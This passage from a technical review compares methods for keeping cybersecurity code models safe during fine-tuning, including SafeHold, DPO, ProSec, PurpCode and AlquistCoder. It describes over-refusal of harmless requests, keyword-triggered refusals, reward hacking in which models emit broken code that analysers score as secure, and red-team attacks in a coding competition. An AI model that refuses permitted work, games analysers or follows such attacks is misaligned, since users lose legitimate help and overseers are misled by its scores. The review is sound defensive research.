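| Misinformation | 14.9–17.6% | 72.9–77.5% | 19.0–22.4% |

Fine-tuning on the original data made every model much less safe in every category. Rewriting the data prevented nearly all of this damage, and in six categories the models ended up safer than before fine-tuning. Misinformation was the exception, where all four models ended up slightly less safe.

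The tests measure less than the category names suggest. The score for "data and model poisoning", for instance, comes from prompts that try to elicit toxic text or malware, not from tests of tampered training data. The "excessive agency" score comes from 60 prompts about code injection and doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its authorised scope. Readers can more safely treat the whole table as a measure of how often a model gives a bad answer to a hostile prompt.

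ElZemity and colleagues didn't train any models on ordinary defensive examples, such as explanations of alerts, so the study also lacks a comparison that a security team would want. Without it, we can't tell how much of the damage came from security as a subject and how much from answers that helpfully described attacks. The answers seem more likely to have caused most of it, given how the loss works. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is benign, as Qi and colleagues found in earlier work that the study cites.

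ElZemity and colleagues say that rewriting the training data preserves the models' technical usefulness, but they report no scores for how well models trained on the rewritten data do security work. The failure rates also don't separate refusals from answers that gave technical help with a warning. A warning may be enough for a student learning about phishing, but it won't stop a criminal from using the rest of the answer.

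The team used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the data, partly because it had weaker safeguards and partly because it could run on their own machines. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama-3 70B either refused to process the attack descriptions or were impractical at that scale.

### Protecting refusals during training

Tian and colleagues designed a method called SafeHold for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The customer supplies the training examples, which the company may not be able to rewrite or even trust, but the company controls the training process.

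In one experiment, three models were fine-tuned on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity version of HarmBench. A simple classifier could still use the models' internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so the models still had this information, but it no longer led them to refuse.

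A model can also start to refuse a request and then comply with it. In another test, on a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on harmful code examples, the researchers picked out 32 requests for which the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, it went on to produce harmful content.

SafeHold therefore protects both the start of a refusal and the rest of it. Before training, the company picks eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. It also records which first tokens the original model would have favoured in response to each request. Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

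$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{anc}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{path}}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. $L_{\text{anc}}$ rises as the model's choice of first token drifts away from the original model's. For each of the eight requests, the program computes

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the current model gives to opening with token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability that the original model gave to it. $L_{\text{anc}}$ is the average over the eight requests. $L_{\text{path}}$ is the same kind of loss as $L_{\text{SFT}}$, but applied to the complete standard refusal. The constants $\lambda$ and $\lambda_c$, which the researchers set to 0.6 and 1.0, control how much the two protective terms count.

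The researchers tested the method on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 300 general harmful requests as the customer's data. Another language model graded the responses, and a manual check of half the responses matched every verdict on whether an attack had succeeded. The table shows averages across the five models.

| Model version | Complied with harmful code requests | Refused harmless requests | Solved programming tasks |
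|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| Fine-tuned with SafeHold | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

SafeHold kept the models safer than the originals, but this is a weak comparison because the originals complied with about half of the harmful requests. It also beat five rival defences, the best of which reduced compliance to 47.37%. Both protective terms were necessary, since compliance was 71.91% with $L_{\text{anc}}$ alone and 43.34% with $L_{\text{path}}$ alone. Strangely, the unprotected models refused more than half of the harmless requests while complying with almost all of the harmful ones. Harmful fine-tuning seems to have made them worse at handling both kinds of request.

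This is good evidence that a company can preserve refusals when a customer's data is entirely harmful. It is much weaker evidence about an honest security team, because the training data contained nothing useful to learn. The programming score comes from HumanEval, which tests general coding, so it doesn't show whether a model could still learn malware analysis from a customer's examples. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a general test of over-refusal, so they don't show how the model would respond to a penetration tester who needs an exploit. A method that rehearses refusals at every training step could plausibly make the model refuse that tester more often.

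### Choosing a remedy

A practitioner can change the data mix, rewrite risky examples, add protective terms to the training objective, or put a separate guard model around the finished system. They can combine these methods, but they still need to rerun safety tests after fine-tuning.

Changing the data mix is the simplest option because it works with any training software. It also lets the developer teach the model where to refuse, by pairing a request it should refuse with a similar one it should carry out. The closest test of this idea in Tian and colleagues' comparison is LiSA, a rival defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data. LiSA cut compliance with harmful requests to 47.37%, which is an improvement but still high. The mix has failed if the model refuses the kinds of misuse in its safety examples but helps with others. Developers should also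 screen the general data in the mix. When Tian and colleagues trained one model on three harmful datasets in turn, the general dataset weakened its refusals of malicious code more than either of the two about code and cybersecurity.

Rewriting suits a team whose best material is attack reports that it needs to keep. The main arguments for it are the Kent results and the fact that the training method stays the same. Someone has to read the new model's answers in full, because the typical failure would be a polite warning followed by complete instructions for an attack. Warnings on routine alerts, or lower scores on real security tasks, would show that the rewriting had gone too far.

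Protective training makes most sense for a company that fine-tunes models on data it doesn't control. It requires only a few trusted examples and adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model, but it needs careful tuning. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the average rate of harmful compliance was 34.75% at the recommended value of $\lambda_c$. Halving the value raised the rate to 69.65%, and doubling it raised the rate to 59.19%. Signs of failure include answers that open with an apology and then help anyway, and refusals of exploit work that the policy allows. An automatic test that checks only for an apology will miss the first kind.

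A guard model is a separate model that screens requests and answers, so it still works when fine-tuning has damaged the main model, and an organisation can replace it without retraining anything. When Weerawardhena and colleagues paired Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct with Meta's LlamaGuard, the share of 400 harmful prompts handled safely rose from 92% to 99%, which cut failures from about 32 to about four. They didn't report how often LlamaGuard blocked legitimate security work, which matters to analysts who routinely paste in malware. Frequent blocks on ordinary casework are one sign that the guard has failed. Another, which the team can see only by testing the main model with the guard switched off, is that the model's safety score falls from one version to the next while the combined score holds steady. The guard is then masking the damage, and anyone who runs the model without it will get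 the unsafe version.

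## Training on preferences between safer and less safe answers

Preference pairs mark the unsafe version of an answer as wrong. Supervised fine-tuning never does this, so a model that has learned from thousands of safe database lookups may still write an unsafe one.

### Making the pairs

Developers of security models mostly need pairs that correct one of these faults:

- Vulnerable code. For the customer lookup described earlier, the preferred answer is the safe function and the rejected one is the function that an attacker can exploit.
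- Needless refusal. An analyst pastes in a suspicious script and asks what it does. The preferred answer explains the script and suggests a detection rule, but doesn't improve the script. The rejected answer declines because the script is malware.
- Harmful help. Someone asks for a program that steals saved passwords. The preferred answer declines and explains why, and the rejected answer contains the program.

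A program can often pick the better of two answers when the worse one has a flaw in its code. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) groups security with correctness as preferences that have an objectively verifiable best solution, and conciseness with those that don't. Whether the model should refuse a request depends on the access policy. A contracted tester should get a working exploit that an anonymous user should be refused, so training on preference pairs that omit who is asking teaches the model to treat both users the same way.

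### How DPO uses a pair

Before DPO, developers usually trained a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. They also penalised the main model for moving too far from a reference model, normally a copy of it saved before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and showed that developers can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

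The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, starts from the model that would best balance reward against the penalty. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, that ideal model gives the answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

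$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The next step is a standard model of choice, which takes the probability that someone prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both answers have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and only probabilities that a computer can calculate remain. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, now takes the place of the ideal model. Its log-probability ratio for an answer is

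$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

which measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. The DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_\theta(y^+) - \rho_\theta(y^-))\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.

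In the customer lookup example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability ratio has reached +2 for the secure function and −3 for the vulnerable one. The secure function is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the vulnerable one about a twentieth as likely. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. This is down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both ratios were zero, and further training will keep widening the gap between the ratios.

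The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.474, although the secure function is now only about 0.37 times as likely as before. The model must then be giving more probability to other answers, which could include code that doesn't run. Developers therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether the model has learned to write the preferred answer.

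### ProSec

Real vulnerabilities are a poor source of pairs because programmers fix most mistakes before they publish their code. An earlier project, SafeCoder, got only 465 usable entries from 145 million code changes on GitHub. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, describe a way to create the mistakes deliberately, which they first published in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Choose a weakness. The team starts from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring software weaknesses. For each weakness and programming language, a general model lists situations in which the weakness tends to arise. One entry is cross-site scripting, in which a website displays a visitor's text without cleaning it and so lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. To expose that weakness, the task has to involve a web application.
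2. Write the tasks. The general model combines each situation with an ordinary coding task. The team generated 10,000 tasks per weakness and kept the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about five dollars per weakness.
3. Collect vulnerable code. The model that the team wants to improve attempts each task several times. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, flags the vulnerable attempts.
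4. Generate fixes. The same model receives its own vulnerable code and a description of the weakness, and rewrites the code. The team keeps only rewrites that the analyser passes. A model can often repair a flaw that someone points out even if it would make the same mistake again unprompted.
5. Add pairs for ordinary tasks. Here the preferred answer is normal code and the rejected one is a security fix that the task doesn't need.
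6. Select the pairs. The team discards code with syntax errors, fixes that skip the unchanged parts, and near-duplicates. It also does a trial training run on the security pairs alone, to see which ordinary answers become less likely as the model learns the fixes. Pairs that protect those answers go into the final dataset.

Both answers come from the model itself, so they stay close to the code it already writes, and training disturbs its other abilities less. ProSec needs invented tasks because only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard dataset led to vulnerable code. Its own tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code.

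For the final training, the team mainly used SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of each answer and trains the model toward a fixed minimum gap between them.

Xu and colleagues report that models trained on ProSec's data generated vulnerable programs 25.2% to 35.4% less often, in relative terms, than the same models trained on SafeCoder's data. The test had 694 tasks designed to provoke insecure code.

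| Model | Vulnerable code before | With SafeCoder data | With ProSec data | Reduction from SafeCoder to ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.57% | 44.72% | 33.47% | 25.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.04% | 40.33% | 26.04% | 35.4% |

The models still wrote vulnerable code in a quarter to a third of attempts, and the improvement varied by language. CodeLlama wrote vulnerable C code in 32.50% of attempts after training on ProSec's data, compared with 56.92% after training on SafeCoder's, but its rate in Python was about 20% with either. The models' average scores on general programming tests rose slightly.

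Part of the improvement comes from the size of ProSec's dataset, which is seven times as large as SafeCoder's. In a smaller test, SafeCoder's data gave a rate of 33.1%, a sample of ProSec's data of the same size gave 28.9%, and the full ProSec dataset gave 25.0%. So about half of the advantage remained when the datasets were the same size. The result also depends on the static analyser, because code with a flaw it can't detect counts as secure in both the training data and the test.

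A team that can tolerate delays could run the analyser every time the model writes code and have the model revise any code the analyser flags. With up to five revisions, Phi-3-mini without ProSec training wrote vulnerable code 26.3% of the time, roughly the same as with it. With up to ten, the rate fell to 19.4%. A programmer waiting for a code suggestion would probably not accept that many rounds.

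### Later work on secure-code pairs

ProSec compares whole programs, but a secure program and a vulnerable one may differ in only a few tokens. Applying the preference loss to the hundreds of tokens they share weakens the signal from the few that differ. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduced localized preference optimisation (LPO), which finds the differing tokens and applies the preference loss only to them. It applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the rest of the secure answer so that the model keeps writing working code.

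The researchers had GPT-4o write their training data, 9,987 pairs of Python programs covering 431 categories of weakness. Each pair comes with an explanation of the flaw and the fix, which the model being trained learns to write before its code. After this training, models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters produced 19–40% fewer security issues on four benchmarks and scored 3–10% better on two tests of general coding.

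In their checks, analysers also found security problems in 37.4% of the generated "secure" answers. After GPT-4o revised its code once using the analysers' reports, 12.7% of the preferred answers still had problems. Three rounds of revision cut this to 9.4%, but the code became over-engineered, and models trained on it wrote worse programs.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) builds on LPO. The newer method trains one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, then uses the differences between their parameters to push the original model towards security. A developer can adjust the strength of that push without retraining the model.

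Preference training may also improve code in ways that have little to do with security. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Sivapiran (2026) trained five code models and their instruction-tuned versions with DPO and a related method. Qualities such as readability and style improved by 10.6% on average. Functional correctness improved by an average of 4.9%, but the gains were unreliable, which suggests that developers shouldn't expect preference pairs to make code work better. The quality benchmark didn't rate security, so the study doesn't confirm ProSec's result.

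Xu and colleagues note that their method trains on a fixed set of answers, and they suggest reinforcement learning with feedback from analysers and compilers as a next step. PurpCode, a later project, used this approach.

### AlquistCoder and its constitutions

A coding assistant has to write secure code, refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes how they made preference pairs for all three behaviours. They built the system at the Czech Technical University for the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which some university teams defended coding models and others attacked them.

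The team used what it calls constitutions to generate most of its training data. A constitution might sound like a list of principles for the model to obey, but here it is a written list of options for one feature of the data, such as the security topic or the CWE category. A program picks an option from each list, sometimes adds an example to start from, and inserts them into a prompt template. This gives the developers control over how much of the dataset covers each topic. An example of secure coding takes four steps:

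1. The program picks a topic and a weakness from the constitutions.
2. Mistral Large 2 writes code on that topic with that weakness.
3. Claude 3.5 writes a question that a user might ask about the code.
4. Claude 3.5 answers with a repaired version, which Amazon CodeGuru, a static analyser, checks.

The developers also read 200 random samples from each dataset. In one early set of conversations, the user chatted about other things for four turns and asked for code only in the fifth. The developers rewrote the template so that the model wouldn't learn this pattern.

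After supervised fine-tuning, the model still wrote vulnerable code and sometimes helped with malicious requests, so the team built preference pairs to correct these failures. When Claude wrote safe code and the team's model wrote vulnerable code for the same prompt, Claude's answer was preferred. For malicious requests, the preferred answer was Claude's refusal, with a reason, and the rejected answer was harmful help from Mistral Large 2, which has weaker safeguards. The team also collected pairs from attacks by rival teams, from two automated attackers it had built, and from students who tried to break the model through a web page.

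The table follows the model through its training. The last column comes from conversations in which a harmless request follows mostly malicious ones.

| Version | Wrote secure code | Attacks that produced vulnerable code | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 73.6% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| After DPO, version 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 36.5% |
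| After DPO, version 2 | 91.2% | 9.2% | 1.7% |

Version 1 scored well in the first two columns but refused more than a third of the harmless requests. The team had noticed that after the model declined a malicious request, it kept refusing needlessly, so they made pairs with these needless refusals as the rejected answers. Those pairs probably explain much of the improvement in version 2, although Kobza and colleagues don't test their effect separately.

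The first two columns may overstate the system's performance because CodeGuru checked both the training data and the code in these tests. All the AlquistCoder versions also had guard models, which the team calls guardrails, while the starting model had none. The public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 gives better evidence about the training itself. Without guardrails, the final model passed 92.59% of the tests in which it wrote Python from instructions, compared with 62.68% for GPT-4. Adding guardrails raised this only to 94.01% and increased refusals of legitimate security requests from 3.87% to 12.0%.

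### Whether preference training goes deep enough

AlquistCoder's tests show what the model does, but a model can refuse the right requests for a poor reason, such as a suspicious phrase. It may then fail to refuse the same request when it is worded differently. Two papers from 2026 examine whether common training methods produce this kind of shallow refusal.

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing models use reasoning when they recognise harmful content. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separate safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly, even from the earliest layers. They were much worse at separating true from false answers to reasoning questions, with accuracy rising above 60% only in later layers. When the researchers switched off the components that mattered most for reasoning, accuracy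 on the reasoning questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while accuracy on safety stayed close to 100%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety training is superficial. Their experiment suggests that a model can recognise plainly harmful content without much reasoning. But reasoning accuracy was not far above chance to begin with, and the main test measured what a classifier could detect inside the model, not what the model would do when someone disguised a request.

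Their remedy is to train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples, Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers 25.99% of the time, averaged across several kinds of disguised and undisguised requests. Adding written reasoning to the examples cut this to 7.57%, with almost no change in general ability.

In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the final answer didn't match. A model might correctly explain why a request was dangerous and then help anyway, or give a safe answer after faulty reasoning. Standard DPO treats the whole output as one answer, so it can't show the model which part was wrong. Alignment-Weighted DPO computes one loss for the reasoning and another for the final answer:

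$$L_{\text{AW-DPO}} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\, L_{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\, L_{\text{answer}}$$

A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately, and the weight $w$ on each part depends on how much the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs differ there. If the scores differ by 1 point in the reasoning and 4 points in the answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so training concentrates on the answer. Hu and colleagues report that this weighting made models more resistant to jailbreaks than standard DPO did. They tested general harmful requests, so the method still needs to be tested on dual-use security work.

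In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways to teach refusal: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. They trained three base models with each method and tested them on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Training method | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
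|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% |
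| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO was the best defence against disguised requests in every model, but the models trained with it refused about a third of harmless requests. Fine-tuning with reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but the model still complied with 38.6% of the harmful requests. Either error rate would be a serious problem for a security team.

The methods also changed how the models refuse. Fine-tuning and ORPO produced internal refusal signals that resembled each other more than either resembled those produced by training with reasoning. In Llama, refusal overlapped with general ability. Strengthening the refusal signal in the fine-tuned model reduced its score on a general-knowledge test from 35.5% to zero. The same kind of change left Gemma's knowledge largely intact. No method produced refusals that were at once spread widely through the model, separate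 from its other abilities, and easy to correct with a small edit.

Nguyen and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that over-refusal makes preference methods such as ORPO unsuitable for security-related work. They trained ORPO on 11,179 prompts built from a safety dataset, whereas the other methods also had 16,000 ordinary instructions, so the data may have caused some of the over-refusal. AlquistCoder's second version rarely refused harmless requests after preference training, although it was tested differently. Small differences in the table also mean little, because one model's responses to 7% of harmless prompts changed when the researchers reran it under the same conditions.

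The two papers seem to disagree about whether reasoning or preferences help more, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't combine the two methods, whereas Hu and colleagues applied preference training to a model that had already learned to reason about safety. Combining the methods looks more promising than using either alone, but the effect on over-refusal in security work remains unknown.

### How biased pairs teach the wrong lesson

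A preference loss falls whenever the model learns a feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, even if it isn't the feature the developer intended.

Preference pairs, like fine-tuning examples, can teach a model to refuse by keyword. If the preferred answer to every prompt containing the word "exploit" is a refusal, adding more such pairs strengthens the habit. The developer needs pairs in which the prompt contains the word but the preferred answer is helpful.

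AlquistCoder's training data contains a preference pair that could cause a similar problem. Rival teams had asked the system to translate vulnerable code from another language into Python, hoping that it would carry the vulnerability over. The developers used the translation as the rejected answer and, as the preferred answer, a refusal on the grounds that the model was designed only for Python. This stops the attack, but it may also teach the model to refuse honest translation requests. A secure translation would have been a better choice for the preferred answer.

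When a model is trained to prefer secure code, the mistake it can most easily learn is to remove whatever the analyser flags. For example, a program may need to run a system command, which is risky if an attacker can influence the command. The secure solution is to restrict what the command can contain, but code that leaves the command out also passes the analyser. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that a model may avoid such functions even when the task requires them. In that study, models trained only on the tokens that differed between the paired answers also learned to produce broken or incoherent code, which analysers could wrongly classify as secure. This is reward hacking, which the extra fine-tuning loss in LPO is meant to prevent.

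ProSec's experiments show that choosing a model by its security score alone can mean choosing one that is much worse at programming. When Xu and colleagues kept only 10% of the pairs for ordinary tasks, the share of vulnerable code fell to 5.92%, but the model's score on general programming fell to 15.28%, from 42.8% before any security training. With 70% of those pairs, the model wrote vulnerable code 25.58% of the time and scored 45.12% on programming.

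Differences between prompts can also distort what a model learns. If the secure examples all come from prompts that mention security and the vulnerable ones from prompts that don't, the model may learn to write secure code only when someone asks for it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) avoids this by drawing the safe and the vulnerable program from the same prompt in the data it uses to locate and adjust a model's internal representation of security. The two programs in each preference pair should also do the same job, as *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* requires. Before training, a developer can run the same functional tests on both programs and discard any pair in which the "secure" program no longer works.

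## Reinforcement learning with written rules and checkable rewards

Preference optimisation usually learns from pairs that developers collect before training, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes during training, so the scores reflect its current mistakes. For the customer lookup, the model might write the function several times. A static analyser checks each version for the database flaw, and a test checks that it finds the right customer. Training then makes the versions that pass both checks more likely.

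### How GRPO learns from scores

PurpCode, Purpl3pwn3rs and XekRung, the three security projects described below, all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the grader gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates the answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

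The standard deviation, std, measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model writes the lookup function four times, and the first two versions pass and the last two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two versions more likely and the last two less likely.

If all four versions pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, although generating and grading it takes as much compute as any other.

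Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XekRung Technical Report*, give the full loss, which in slightly different notation is:

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \lambda\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The ratio $s_i$ is the current model's probability of writing answer $i$ divided by the model's probability of writing it when the answer was generated. The ratio starts at 1, and training lowers the loss by raising the ratio for answers with a positive advantage and reducing it for the others. The clip function limits how much one group can change the model. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the loss stops falling once an answer with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, using the same measure $D$ as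 SafeHold, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

### PurpCode's two stages

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) adapts deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns written safety rules and then practises applying them. The University of Illinois team that developed PurpCode won the defenders' side of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which AlquistCoder also entered.

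The first stage, rule learning, is supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason from the rules. The team makes each example as follows:

1. Take a prompt, such as a request for code that loads a settings file in the YAML format.
2. Show the model the rules. Some tell it to consider what the user intends, and then either refuse or help with the safe part of the request. Others list allowed and prohibited content. The rest are coding hints chosen for that prompt, because the CWE catalogue has 943 entries, too many to include each time. For the settings file, the hint recommends a loading function that is safe to use on untrusted files.
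3. Have the model write eight answers, each starting with a safety analysis.
4. Check the answers automatically and keep one that passes, if any does.
5. Fine-tune the model on the prompt and that answer, with only a short reminder of the safety guidelines. The coding hint is gone from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it.

The first stage used about 32,000 prompts. The second, reinforcement learning, used about 143,000, which covered secure coding, malicious requests, ordinary programming and basic security questions. CodeGuru checked code for vulnerabilities, and the team ran programs against tests to see whether they worked. A language model judged whether answers helped an attacker and whether they properly addressed the harmless security questions. An answer generally got a reward of 1 if it passed every check that applied and 0 if it failed any.

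Because training rewards both safety and usefulness, the model can't reach a high average reward by refusing everything. The team also tried reinforcement learning without rule learning, but the starting model's safety reasoning wasn't good enough for the rewards to improve it.

To avoid wasting time on groups with equal rewards, the training program uses the share of useful prompts in the previous batch to estimate how many to draw next. If the team wants 100 useful prompts and half of the last batch was useful, the program draws 200. DAPO, an existing method, draws repeatedly until it has enough useful prompts and discards any extras. In the team's comparison, DAPO discarded 15% of the useful prompts and took 694 seconds per update, compared with 611 for the new method.

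### What PurpCode gained

For the competition, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model supplied by Amazon. For their report on the tournament, Liu and colleagues replayed about 1,000 conversations, each up to five turns long, in which rival university teams had attacked the model. The results below are for the third tournament.

| Version | Attacks resisted | Coding problems solved | Security questions answered |
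|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 32.8% | 57.6% | 95.5% |
| After rule learning | 66.7% | 53.5% | 97.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 54.1% | 96.0% |

Rule learning doubled the share of attacks that the model resisted, and reinforcement learning multiplied it by a further 1.2. The model answered slightly more security questions than before, so it didn't become safer by refusing them. Its score fell 3.5 points on the coding problems in the table but rose 0.3 points on a second, easier set. The gain from rule learning is a little smaller, about 1.8 times, when measured against Amazon's own chat version of the model, which resisted 36.5% of the attacks.

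The final model stopped nearly 98% of the attacks from the first two tournaments, which were easier to resist. The developers had studied earlier attacks to improve their training data, so the third tournament is probably the best guide to how the model would handle new attacks.

The team also applied both stages to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared the result with the same model trained with the SafeCoder and ProSec methods described earlier.

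| Measure | Starting model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rule learning | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Wrote secure code when attacked | 47.9% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| Wrote code that was secure and worked (CWEval) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Answered harmless cyber requests | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
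| Handled cyberattack requests safely | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Solved programming tasks (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Solved programming tasks (MBPP+) | 68.5% | 59.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

PurpCode made the model much more likely to write secure code and also reduced over-refusal, a combination that few methods in earlier sections achieved. But reinforcement learning did not improve the model's score on CWEval, the only test here that requires a program to be both secure and correct. CWEval scores move in steps of 4 points, so the gap between ProSec and PurpCode may come from a single task.

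The larger PurpCode-32B scored 48% on CWEval, below general models of the time such as DeepSeek-R1 (84%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (76%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to weaker general coding ability. The other version of their paper omits this comparison and reports that PurpCode-32B beats the same models at writing secure code. The CWEval result matters at least as much, because programmers need code that works.

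The reinforcement learning used only single requests, which may leave the model weaker against attacks spread over a conversation. PurpCode-32B resisted 87.8% of such attacks in one test. Liu and colleagues report 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same test in one version of the paper and 70.7% in the other, so it isn't clear which model did better.

### Purpl3pwn3rs and the value of reasoning

Purpl3pwn3rs, a Carnegie Mellon University team, trained the same Amazon model for the same competition. They also had it reason from written rules before answering, but they divided the work between two copies. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes the two roles. The moderator decides whether a request is acceptable, then answers or refuses. The refiner looks for vulnerabilities in any code the moderator wrote and repairs any it finds. The refiner had to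 learn to find flaws itself because the competition didn't allow teams to run a static analyser while answering users.

A stronger teacher model, given the full rules, wrote the moderator's training examples. The moderator was trained only on the teacher's reasoning and answers, so it could learn a rule only if some example cited that rule. An early version named secure coding practices in its answers. Attackers could exploit this by telling the model to break the practice it had just mentioned, so the team had the teacher omit such references from its final answers.

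Fine-tuning on these examples raised the share of safe responses to replayed attacks from 81.8% to 96.5%. On a separate test, it cut vulnerabilities in the model's code by 98.5%. The score on competition-style coding problems also rose, from 50.2% to 68.8%. These tests came from the team's own data and from Amazon's development sets, and live attackers succeeded more often. In the second tournament, Purpl3pwn3rs resisted 86.6% of attacks, the highest rate of any team. That figure can't be compared directly with PurpCode's 81.3%, because the attackers had adapted their prompts to each model.

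After fine-tuning, the moderator handled most prompts so consistently that nearly 90% of groups had equal rewards, which provide no training signal. The team balanced the dataset between malicious and harmless prompts and added every conversation that had produced vulnerable code, but 87.5% of prompts still gave no signal. Even so, reinforcement learning reduced vulnerabilities by 99.7% from the original level, with almost no drop in performance on Amazon's public coding and security tests.

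One of the team's experiments casts doubt on whether written reasoning makes a model safer. They fine-tuned two versions of the refiner on the same code, one with the reasoning and one without. The version that reasoned from the rules fixed 51.5% of the vulnerable programs from tournament logs, while the version that went straight to the corrected code fixed 67.3%. The team noticed this only after choosing the reasoning version for reinforcement learning. Reasoning may help more with judging a user's intent than with repairing code, but neither team tested this. PurpCode's comparison with ProSec doesn't show whether reasoning helps, because the two methods also differ in their training data and rewards.

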